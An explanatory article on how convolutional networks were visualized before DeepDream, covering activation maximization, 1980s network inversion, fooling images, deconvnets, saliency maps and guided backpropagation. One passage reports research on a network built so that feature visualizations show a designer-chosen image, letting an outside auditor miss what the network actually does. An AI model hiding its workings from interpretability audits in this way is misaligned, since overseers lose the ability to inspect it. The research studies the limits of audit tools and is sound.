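# The precursors of DeepDream: how convolutional networks were visualized before 2015

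## Background: convolutional networks and gradients with respect to the image

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns to sort images into categories from labelled examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. From 2012 such networks set records in image recognition, but the people who trained them could say little about how they worked, because a trained network consists mostly of millions of numbers. Researchers therefore looked for ways to turn those numbers into pictures that show what a given part of a network responds to. Most of the components of DeepDream, a Google technique for altering photographs, came from these methods.

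### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and outputs one probability per category. A stack of layers connects the input to the output, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer beneath. Each of these numbers is called a *unit*, or neuron, and its value for a particular image is its *activation*.

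The lower layers are convolutional, which means that they apply small grids of weights called filters. In the first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network, each filter covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so it has 147 weights. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products and a constant. The sum is large where the patch is bright under the positive weights and dark under the negative ones. The filter then moves two pixels along and the network computes the next sum with the same weights, until the filter has covered the whole image.

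The next step, rectification, applies the function relu(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The name is short for rectified linear unit. Without a nonlinear function like this between layers, a single layer could replace the whole stack, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The grid of activations that one filter produces across the image is called a *feature map*. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 filters and so produces 96 feature maps, which the second layer treats much like an image with 96 colour channels instead of three.

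Some layers also shrink their maps by max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood. A response then persists when the object shifts slightly, but its exact position is lost. Zeiler and Fergus's network also evens out the contrast between maps. After five convolutional layers, 256 maps of 6 by 6 remain, or 9,216 numbers, each of which depends on a large part of the photograph.

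The top layers are fully connected, so that every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers below it. The last of them gives one number per category, the *class score*. A function called softmax turns the scores S into probabilities:

p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

It is often useful to treat all the layers up to a given one as a single function. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, write this function as Φ and call its value Φ(x) for an image x the image's *code*, also called its representation. In a network with 1,000 categories, the code just before the softmax has 1,000 numbers, while the photograph has about 150,000, so many different images must share nearly the same code.

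The 1,000 categories come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its 2012 competition supplied 1.3 million training images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, describes the network now known as AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, with 500,000 neurons and 60 million parameters (the weights and constants that training sets). Zeiler and Fergus report that AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4% on the 2012 benchmark, against 26.1% for the runner-up. They attribute the revival of convolutional networks to larger training sets, fast graphics processors and better ways to keep a large model from memorizing its examples.

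AlexNet became the standard network for visualization studies. Zeiler and Fergus used a modified version, and Mahendran and Vedaldi ran their experiments on a close copy.

### Why only the first layer can be displayed directly

The first layer is easy to visualize. Before rectification, a first-layer unit computes w·x + b, where x is the patch of pixels, w the filter and b the constant. Among patches with the same vector length, the patch proportional to w gives the largest w·x. Printing the weights as colours therefore shows the patch to which the unit responds most.

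In networks trained on handwritten digits, these pictures often look like pen strokes. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, as showing edges at various angles, stripes of various widths and blobs of contrasting colour. Zeiler and Fergus noticed from such pictures that AlexNet's filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and partly for that reason they shrank the filters in their own version to 7 by 7.

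This method doesn't work for the second layer, because each weight there multiplies an activation in one of 96 feature maps, not the brightness of a pixel. One can print a second-layer filter as 96 small grey grids, but a light square in the 37th grid only means that the filter gives a large weight to the response of first-layer filter 37 at that position.

Multiplying the weights of the two layers together does not give a usable picture in pixels either, because there is a rectification between them. Suppose pixel a is immediately to the left of pixel b. One first-layer unit computes max(0, a − b), so it responds to an edge that is brighter on the left, and another computes max(0, b − a), so it responds to an edge that is brighter on the right. A second-layer unit that adds the two responds to both kinds of edge. Its own weights are 1 and 1, which would appear as two identical squares. Traced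 back to the pixels, its weights are (1, −1) when a is larger and (−1, 1) when b is larger, and their average is blank. No single picture of weights shows that the unit responds to both kinds of edge.

Pooling and several more layers make the number of such cases enormous. Zeiler and Fergus wrote in 2013 that visualization was common practice but "mostly limited to the 1st layer". The methods that led to DeepDream were all attempts to visualize the layers above it.

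### Backpropagation, with the weights or with the image

Most of these methods use the same calculation that trains the network. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to shrink the difference between the actual output and the desired one. The derivative of the error with respect to a weight shows which way to move it. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute all these derivatives in one pass from the top layer down. During this pass, a filter multiplies the incoming derivatives by its weights. A rectified unit passes a derivative on if the unit's summed input was positive and blocks it otherwise, and a pooling step sends it to the position that held the maximum.

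Each training step leaves the images unchanged and updates each weight w to w − η ∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η is a small step size. Zeiler and Fergus trained in batches of 128 images for 70 passes through the training set, or roughly 700,000 steps, which took about 12 days on one graphics card.

The sweep can continue past the lowest weights to the image, where one more application of the chain rule gives the derivative with respect to each pixel. To visualize a network, one freezes the weights, picks an activation or a class score, and computes how it would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter. These derivatives, one for each colour channel of each pixel, form the *image gradient*.

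A unit with two pixels is enough to see it work. Let

h = max(0, 2a − b)

and start from the image (a, b) = (1, 1). The sum inside is 1, so h = 1. Since the sum is positive, the rectification lets the derivatives through, and the image gradient is (2, −1): brightening a raises h, and brightening b lowers it. A step of 0.1 along the gradient changes the image to (1.2, 0.9), and h rises to 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5. A training step that raised h would have left the image alone. The derivatives of h with respect to its weights 2 and −1 are the pixel values, (1, 1), so the weights would become 2.1 and −0.9 and h would rise to 1.2.

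For this unit, the image gradient is the filter itself, (2, −1), which could be displayed without computing a gradient. For a unit in a deeper layer, the gradient gives the pixel weights for the current image, which the second-layer weights could not provide. These pixel weights are valid only near that image, and a different photograph will generally have a different gradient.

The toy unit also has the two defects that the method has in full-size networks. First, h can increase without limit. Another step along the gradient gives (1.4, 0.8) and h = 2, the next gives h = 2.5, and further steps soon push the pixels outside the range of any real photograph. Second, at the image (0, 1) the sum is −1, so h is zero, the gradient is (0, 0), and there is no direction to move in. Repeating the gradient steps for a unit in a deep network is called *activation maximization*.

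### Network inversion in the 1980s

The idea of optimizing a network's input dates from 1986, the same year as the paper on backpropagation. Williams, a coauthor of that paper, pointed out in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error* (1986) that given any two of a network's input, weights and output, one can look for the third. Running the network forward gives the output, and training is a search for the weights. One can also fix the weights and the desired output and look for the input, using the same squared error and almost the same derivation as in training.

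Williams tried this on a much smaller version of NETtalk, a network that converts text to speech sounds. His version read three letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. He trained it on seven words: can, car, con, wan, war, was and won. Then he fixed the weights and used the network in reverse, to spell a word from its sounds. All unknown letter units started at the same small value, typically 0.1, and he adjusted them over about 50 steps for each sound.

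Williams deliberately chose difficult words. In the network's notation, "car" and "con" begin with the same two sounds, so the vowel letter can't be determined until the last consonant is given. In every such test, the correct vowel was clearly the strongest candidate once the last sound was given. Williams called the network quite small and the problems quite simple, and noted that in general many inputs will fit a given output.

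Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the method for continuous networks with any number of layers. They too reported that the answer is not unique and depends on where the search starts. They proposed inversion as a tool to examine trained networks, find out which features the networks detect and test their reliability, which is closer to the purpose of the later visualization work. Linden (1992), in *Re: Network Inversion*, a message to an internet discussion group, mentions experiments with handwritten digits and names Williams's paper as the earliest he had found. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, trace the idea back to "at least" Linden's 1989 work, but Williams's paper came three years earlier. By 1995 inversion was a standard function of the Stuttgart neural network simulator,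 whose manual explains it in *The Algorithm* (1995).

J. P. Lewis, at the New York Institute of Technology, used gradients with respect to the input to compose music. In *Creation By Refinement*, Lewis (1988) trained a network to rate five-note melodies as well formed or not, using thirty examples he had composed by hand. He then fed it random notes and changed them by gradient descent until the rating was good. Like the good examples, the resulting tunes moved mostly by small steps and by the intervals of a chord, but they lacked the examples' tendency to end on the opening note. Lewis conceded that an ordinary composing algorithm could have done as well.

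Three years later he moved on to pictures. Lewis (1991), in *Shape and Texture Generation by Neural Network Creation Paradigm*, shows curved "doodles" and a texture from a network trained on images of a single circle, 64 pixels on a side. He also imagined, without much confidence, a network that would learn to recognize great paintings and then produce new ones.

The main difficulty, which Lewis recognized, is that a network may give a high rating to inputs that look nothing like the examples, because it was never trained to reject them. He illustrated this with a network that learned the exclusive-or function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. After training on the legal inputs, the network also accepted the meaningless pair (0.5, 0.5). His remedy was to add each bad creation to the training set as a counterexample and train again.

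Retraining the network after each bad solution is feasible with two inputs or five notes, but hopeless with 150,000 pixel values and a single score to raise, because the bad solutions are practically endless. The later remedy leaves the network unchanged and restricts the image with an *image prior*, a penalty or constraint that favours images with the statistics of natural photographs, for example by keeping neighbouring pixels similar. Mahendran and Vedaldi regard the early algorithms as similar to their own, except that the early algorithms lacked such priors and had not yet been applied to the new generation of deep networks. Williams and Lewis had no network trained on a million photographs, so even a perfect search could not have produced an image of a dog or a banana.

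Convolutional networks and gradients with respect to the image were both available by 2015. On June 18 of that year, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published the technique that became DeepDream in *Inceptionism* (2015), a post on Google's research blog. The technique alters a photograph so that a chosen layer of a network responds more strongly to whatever that layer already detects there. They released the code as *DeepDream* (2015) on July 1.

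## Images synthesized to excite a unit or a class

### Activation maximization

The obvious way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones with the highest activations. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, saw drawbacks in this. Someone has to decide how many photographs to keep and work out what they have in common, and often only part of each photograph matters to the unit. Nor is there any need to restrict the search to images that already exist. Their method, which they named activation maximization, looks among all possible images for

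x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's summed input with the network's weights held fixed, and ‖x‖ is the image's length as a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. This definition avoids both defects of the toy unit in the previous section. With the length fixed at ρ, the search can only redistribute brightness among the pixels, so h can't grow without limit. Because h is the sum before the nonlinearity, it still has a gradient where the sum is negative.

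The search starts from random pixel values between 0 and 1. The program computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the image, takes a step along it and rescales the image to the length ρ. Erhan and colleagues set ρ to the average length of the training images. The program repeats these steps until the activation hardly rises.

Activation maximization for a first-layer unit with weights (3, 4) and ρ = 1 might start from the image (1, 0), where h = 3. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so a step of 0.1 gives (1.3, 0.4). Rescaling to length 1 gives (0.96, 0.29), where h = 4.04. The next round raises h to 4.56, and the image approaches (0.6, 0.8), where h = 5. This limit is the weight vector divided by its length, so in the first layer activation maximization just reproduces the filter. In higher layers, the gradient changes from step to step and h may have several local maxima.

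### The experiments of 2009

Erhan and colleagues worked three years before AlexNet, with much smaller networks that learned from unlabelled images. Some were deep belief networks, which model how probable an image is and can generate new images. The others were stacked denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore an image from a corrupted copy. The training images were either 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or 100,000 patches of nature photographs of 12 by 12 pixels.

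For each unit in the second and third layers, they ran the search from nine random starts and kept the result with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern and nearly the same activation, even though a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the image. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the response of such a unit tends to have a single dominant peak. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units in the layer and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the unit they came from.

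Some third-layer patterns from the digit networks looked like malformed digits, and the patch networks had units for gratings and corners. The first-layer filters of one deep belief network looked so poor that one might have dismissed the whole model, but its second layer contained clean edges and gratings.

On slightly larger patches, of 20 by 20 pixels, different starting points no longer converged to a single peak. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked because small patches and digits are simple, and they hoped that convolutional networks would make it work on larger images. An ImageNet crop has about a thousand times as many numbers as a 12 by 12 patch.

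Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximization with two other techniques. The first, which works only for deep belief networks, fixes a unit at 1 and generates images from the network. These samples look like training examples. Their average is usually one digit or two superimposed, and it reflects the other units involved as well as the one being studied. The second technique adds up the filters of the layer below, weighted by their connections to the unit. It ignores the nonlinearity between the layers and requires choosing how many filters to include, which they set at 100 by eye. As long as the lower units are not saturated, the sum is roughly the direction of the image gradient, so it resembles a single step of activation maximization. Activation maximization gave sharper patterns, but they had no objective measure for ranking the three techniques.

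### Class images

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) applied the method to a network with a billion connections, trained on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. One unit distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, and the image of fixed norm that excited it most looked like a face. The method also produced corresponding images for a cat-face unit and a human-body unit.

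To find the face unit in the first place, they had needed a separate set of labelled pictures. A network trained on labels has one output per category, so there is nothing to look for. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to make class images from a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, as far as they knew for the first time. They maximized

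S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the class score of the image I and λ sets the penalty on large pixel values. The penalty does the same job as the fixed length. For a linear score with weights (3, 4), the maximum lies at (3, 4)/(2λ), and λ = 2.5 gives (0.6, 0.8) again.

Simonyan and colleagues started the search from an image of zeros. During training, they had subtracted the average training image from every photograph, so an image of zeros represented that average, a featureless blur. At the end of the search, they added the average back to get a picture they could display.

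Simonyan and colleagues maximized the class score rather than the softmax probability, because the probability can rise without any change in that score. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the last two to −1 and −2 raises the first probability from 0.67 to 0.94, although the first score is still 2 and the image contains no more of that class. They also tried maximizing the probability, but the pictures were less distinct.

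The class images contain recognizable parts, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, but the parts repeat all over the picture and do not form a single animal or object.

### High scores for unrecognizable images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that a network can give high scores to images that people can't recognize. An evolutionary algorithm changed images at random and kept, for each class, the one to which AlexNet gave the highest probability. The researchers had hoped this would produce recognizable pictures. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, the results looked like television static, but after 20,000 generations AlexNet classified such images with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. A second version built images from formulas that favour symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's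 median confidence in these images was 88%, similar to that for real photographs, but most of the generated images were still unrecognizable.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the class-image experiment with gradient ascent and reached 99.99% confidence, again with mostly unrecognizable results, so a high score does not guarantee a recognizable image. The result is weaker evidence against class images than it seems, because they maximized the softmax probability, which Simonyan and colleagues had advised against. When Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty, the images became more recognizable and the confidence fell only slightly.

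Many of the evolved images contain features of their class. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Removing some copies of a repeated element often lowered AlexNet's confidence slightly, which suggests that its output depends more on the presence of parts than on their arrangement.

Nguyen and colleagues explained the result by arguing that a classifier only has to learn to separate the classes, so the region of image space it assigns to "starfish" can extend far beyond any photograph of a starfish. Mahendran and Vedaldi likewise described such networks as essentially unspecified outside the natural images used to train them, and gave this as their reason for using an image prior.

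Lewis's old remedy, retraining with the bad solutions as counterexamples, had mixed success. A digit network was as easy to fool after fifteen rounds as before. For the ImageNet network, one round cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network had partly learned to detect the style of the images. People had bred 70 recognizable pictures with the same kind of formula, and the network put 45 of them in the class for fooling images.

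### Stronger priors and several starts

Zeiler and Fergus had raised a different objection in 2013. They wrote that activation maximization needs careful initialization and gives no information about a unit's invariances, meaning the changes to an image that leave its activation high. For example, a single picture of a dog's face does not show whether the unit would respond to the same face in profile.

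Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, responded to both problems, the unrecognizable images and the missing invariances. Their update is

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

where a is the activation, η the step size and r an operation that makes the image slightly more natural after each step. They combined four such operations:

- shrinking all pixel values a little, against extreme pixels;
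- blurring the image every few steps, against fine-grained noise;
- setting the faintest pixels to zero, so that the background stays empty;
- setting pixels to zero if they contribute little to the activation, which the product of pixel value and gradient estimates.

They also offered a tentative explanation of why the noise appears. In the first layer, the filters for the coarsest edges activated about 17 times as strongly on average as the filters for the finest edges. If the second layer compensates with larger weights for the fine filters, the gradient passes back through those weights and changes fine detail the most.

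Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings for the four operations and chose four combinations that complemented each other. They reported that one can guess the class from the resulting set of images in nearly every case. Some class images show beetles with a coherent structure more than 100 pixels across. None of the operations contains information about beetles, so the shape must come from the network. They concluded that earlier priors had been too weak and that a classifier's weights hold more than the few features that distinguish classes. Their evidence is their own impression of images that they partly picked by hand.

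To address the criticism about invariances, they ran the search from several random starts and showed nine images for each unit. One feature map in the fifth layer responds most strongly to dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. The nine training images with the highest activations contain no flowers, while some of the synthesized images hint at them. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey from 2019, warns that the top nine photographs may show only one of many kinds of feature that a unit prefers, and that a photograph of a bird on a branch can't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Using several starts makes a second kind of feature more likely to appear, but nine images may not be enough.

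### Tests with people

By 2017, researchers at Google had refined the method further, named it feature visualization, and made it the standard tool for studying individual units. A group in Tübingen then measured whether the images help people predict what a unit does.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two photographs and asked which one strongly activated a feature map of Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. As a guide, participants saw either images synthesized for that feature map or the photographs that excited it most. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesized images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. With only one image as a guide,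 accuracy was about 65% for synthesized images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople.

Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the question is about photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on natural images. The test was also easy, since each pair had one photograph with a very high activation and one with a very low activation.

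Synthesized images should be most useful where photographs mislead. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs can't easily show which of the two activates a unit, while a synthesized image might contain only the eye. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this by covering part of a photograph with a square, in two different places, and asking people which version activated the unit more.

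| Guide shown to participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesized images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |

The pictures helped a little, but the synthesized ones helped no more than the others. Choosing the version in which the main object remained visible would have scored 63%. The two lead authors, who had designed the task, scored only slightly better than the paid participants. Synthesis is supposed to have the advantage of isolating the cause of a response, but that advantage did not appear where it should have been largest. The test covered only one network and one shape of occlusion.

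### How far the images can mislead

A synthesized image might excite a unit by a route through the network that photographs never take. To test this in Inception V1, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared the activations that a class image produces in each layer with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The class images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

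They also built a network to make the method produce misleading images. An added unit detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthesized image, which is easy because the search starts from noise, and switches between two circuits. Accuracy on photographs falls only from 69.1% to 68.7%, while activation maximization produces whatever picture the designer has chosen, such as the Mona Lisa. An outside auditor who relied on these images could therefore miss what the network does.

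The mathematical reason is that the highest point of a function says little about the rest of it. Consider two units whose activation depends on one pixel x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = x¹⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

Suppose two functions, f and g, are both lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1, with the same values at those points. Their visualizations are identical, even though f is 0.001 and g is 0.999 at x = 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images give a unit's lowest and highest activations doesn't guarantee a better prediction of its activation on a new image than guessing the midpoint between those two values.

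This rules out a guarantee, but the images may still be useful, since people in the first Tübingen experiment got 82% right. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using the images alongside real photographs to explore a network and suggest hypotheses, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use activation maximization, but increasingly on targets other than single units. Because a unit often responds to several unrelated things, many researchers now train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *SALVE* (2025) synthesizes images for such features from random noise, penalizing large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted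 Activation Maximization* (2025) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity from a network's activations, to show what regions of the human visual cortex respond to. Other work uses real images instead of synthesized ones. For example, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) displays the image patches that activate a feature most.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that searching for the maximum is itself the mistake, because the most extreme image is rarely a typical one. They draw samples from the distribution

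q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image, s(x) the feature's activation and β the strength of the pull towards high activations. For p they use a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images. They tested this on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, with activations at comparable levels across the methods. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The diffusion samples averaged 2.92, and images from MACO, a 2023 version of activation maximization, averaged 1.92.

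Yosinski and colleagues suggested in 2015 that a learned prior would bring out more structure than their hand-made one. However, sampling with a learned prior is slower, and Zhou and colleagues concede that a prior for natural images can hide evidence that looks unnatural but affects the network's output.

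## Projections from real photographs: deconvnets and saliency maps

### The deconvnet

Activation maximization produces synthetic images, and a unit may respond differently to photographs. The alternative is to start with a photograph that strongly activates the unit and trace the activation back to the pixels that caused it. Zeiler and Fergus did this with a deconvnet, a procedure that runs a network's layers in reverse. Deconvnets began in 2010 as a way to learn features without labels, but Zeiler and Fergus's version needs no training of its own because it reuses the filters of a trained network.

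The program runs the photograph through the network, keeps one activation and sets all the others in its layer to zero. It then repeats three steps for each layer on the way down to the pixels:

1. **Unpool.** Max pooling has no exact inverse, so during the forward pass the program records the position of each maximum in variables called switches. On the way back, it returns the value to that position and puts zeros elsewhere. If a neighbourhood held (1, 5, 2), a signal of 3 from above becomes (0, 3, 0).
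2. **Rectify.** Rectified feature maps contain no negative values, so the program also sets negative values in the reconstruction to zero.
3. **Filter.** The program applies the transposed filters, which means the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally. In the forward direction, a filter turns a patch into one number. In reverse, one number spreads out over a patch in proportion to the same weights.

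The switches come from the photograph, so the same unit gives a different picture for each photograph. Zeiler and Fergus stressed that the projections are not samples from the model. A projection that looks like a dog's eye is a reworked piece of a photograph of a dog, whereas an eye in a class image comes from the weights alone.

### What the projections showed

Zeiler and Fergus had criticized activation maximization for giving no information about a unit's invariances, so for each feature map they projected the nine strongest activations in the validation photographs. They printed the corresponding patches of the photographs alongside. The nine patches usually vary more than the nine projections, which leave out much of what doesn't contribute to the activation. For one map in the fifth layer, the patches seem to have little in common, but the projections all show the grass in the background.

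The second layer responds to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and the third to text and textures such as mesh. The fourth layer has feature maps for dog faces and birds' legs. The fifth responds to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. Zeiler and Fergus noted that the projections exaggerate the discriminative parts of an image, such as the eyes and noses of dogs. Projections made during training showed that the lower layers settled within a few passes through the data, while the upper ones needed 40 to 50.

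The projections also helped to improve the network. In AlexNet's second layer they contained aliasing, a false pattern caused by sampling an image too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus traced it to the first layer's stride, the distance the filter moves at each step. They reduced the stride from 4 pixels to 2 and the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. On the validation set, the top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct category is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.1% for their replication of AlexNet to 16.5% for the modified network. Some of this gain may have come from two other changes, a different stride in the second layer and denser connections in layers three to five.

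Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and measured the network's response at each position, to check that the projections show what activates a feature map. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest fifth-layer map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face reduced the map's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest map responded to lettering on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. A projection can therefore correctly show what activates its feature map without showing what decides the classification. Zeiler and Fergus took the drops in activation as validating their other projections too, but they show only three photographs, and a grey square can confirm the location of a pattern but not its details.

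### Saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues looked for the pixels that affect a class score. If the score S were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A real class score is far from linear, but close to a given photograph I₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and w is the image gradient. For each pixel, the saliency map M keeps the largest magnitude among the three colour channels:

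M = max(|w_red|, |w_green|, |w_blue|)

A pixel with derivatives (0.2, −0.7, 0.1) gets the value 0.7. The map drops the sign, so it doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the most influence on the class score to lie on the object. They tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, where a program has to name an object and draw a box around it. Their network had learned only from category labels. Because a saliency map may cover just the most distinctive part of an object, they used the map as a starting point for segmenting the image by colour. Pixels in the top 5% of saliency supplied the object's colours, those in the bottom 30% supplied the background's, and the box enclosed the largest connected region of object pixels. This method had a top-5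 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for their group's entry the year before, both of which had trained with boxes.

A saliency map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the score. Suppose a score rises with the brightness x of one pixel until x = 1 and then stays level, as 1 − max(0, 1 − x) does. At x = 2 the pixel has raised the score from 0 to 1, but the derivative is zero, so the pixel is black in the saliency map. Integrated gradients, a later method, averages the derivative along a path from a blank image to the photograph and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel. Here that gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the pixel's full contribution.

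### The difference at the rectification

Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvnet is almost the same calculation as the image gradient. At a convolution, both apply the flipped filter to the signal from above, and at max pooling, both send the signal to the position stored in the switch. They differ only at rectification, where backpropagation blocks the signal if the forward input was negative, while the deconvnet blocks it if the signal itself is negative.

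Simonyan and colleagues considered the gradient more general than the deconvnet because backpropagation works for any layer. They applied it to class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus had projected from convolutional layers.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, applied both rules at once and named the result guided backpropagation. Take three units whose forward inputs are 2, −1 and 3, and which receive the signals −5, 4 and 1 from above:

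| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal from above | −5 | 4 | 1 |
| Passed down by the gradient | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Passed down by the deconvnet | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Passed down by guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unit 1 was active, and increasing its output would have lowered the chosen activation. The gradient includes this negative effect, but the deconvnet discards it. Unit 2 was inactive, so a small change to its input would have had no effect, but the deconvnet still passes its signal back. Guided backpropagation keeps only the signal from unit 3, which was active and helped raise the chosen activation. Of the three results, only the gradient is a true derivative of the chosen activation.

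Springenberg and colleagues needed the new rule because their network had no pooling layers and therefore no switches, without which the deconvnet gave no sharp, recognizable structure for the higher layers. They reasoned that a unit in a higher layer responds to many different patterns, so a clear picture has to depend on a particular photograph. Guided backpropagation uses the record of which units were active for that photograph. It gave sharper pictures than the deconvnet even in a network trained with pooling.

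### Does the picture depend on the chosen unit?

A projection depends on both the chosen unit and the information recorded from the photograph (the switches and the list of active units). To separate their effects, Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), kept the recorded information fixed and replaced the most active unit with a random one, or with a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures hardly changed, especially those from deep layers. Even the area a picture covers depends mostly on how much of the photograph the unit is connected to, which weakens the grey-square test as a validation.

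They compared the recorded information to the phases in a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves. Keeping the position of every wave but randomizing its strength leaves the outlines of the original image visible. The switches and the list of active units likewise preserve where things are in the photograph, whatever signal is sent down through the network. Activation maximization avoids this problem because it starts from noise and updates the switches and active units at every step.

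Mahendran and Vedaldi found the same weakness in the gradient. A saliency map highlights the main object for almost any class score one selects, though it is still good enough for finding objects. On 4,276 photographs with hand-drawn outlines, segmentations from AlexNet's saliency maps overlapped the outlines by 57.1% on average (the shared area divided by the combined area). The deconvnet had 48.3%, barely more than the 46.3% for a fixed blob in the middle of the image.

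Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, judged the gradient more favourably. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the pictures that each method produced for them. The average distance was much larger for saliency maps than for deconvnet projections or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The saliency map changed considerably, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same.

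The two papers agree about the deconvnet and guided backpropagation but seem to contradict each other about the gradient, perhaps only because they measured different things. Mahendran and Vedaldi looked at which object a map highlights, while Nie and colleagues compared maps pixel by pixel. Two noisy maps can differ at nearly every pixel and still both be brightest on the same object.

### Clear pictures from random weights

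Nie and colleagues also explained why guided backpropagation gives such clear pictures. They proved that in a shallow convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the method approximately reproduces the input photograph, regardless of the class chosen.

Four filters with two weights each illustrate the argument: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Given the patch (1, 0), only the first two are active. Their sum is (2, 0), which has the same direction as the patch, because every active filter has a positive component along the patch and the perpendicular components cancel. Their difference is (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the patch. Guided backpropagation removes negative signals, so it only adds active filters, and with many random filters the total comes close to the patch. The gradient adds some active filters and subtracts others, which produces noise in a random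 network.

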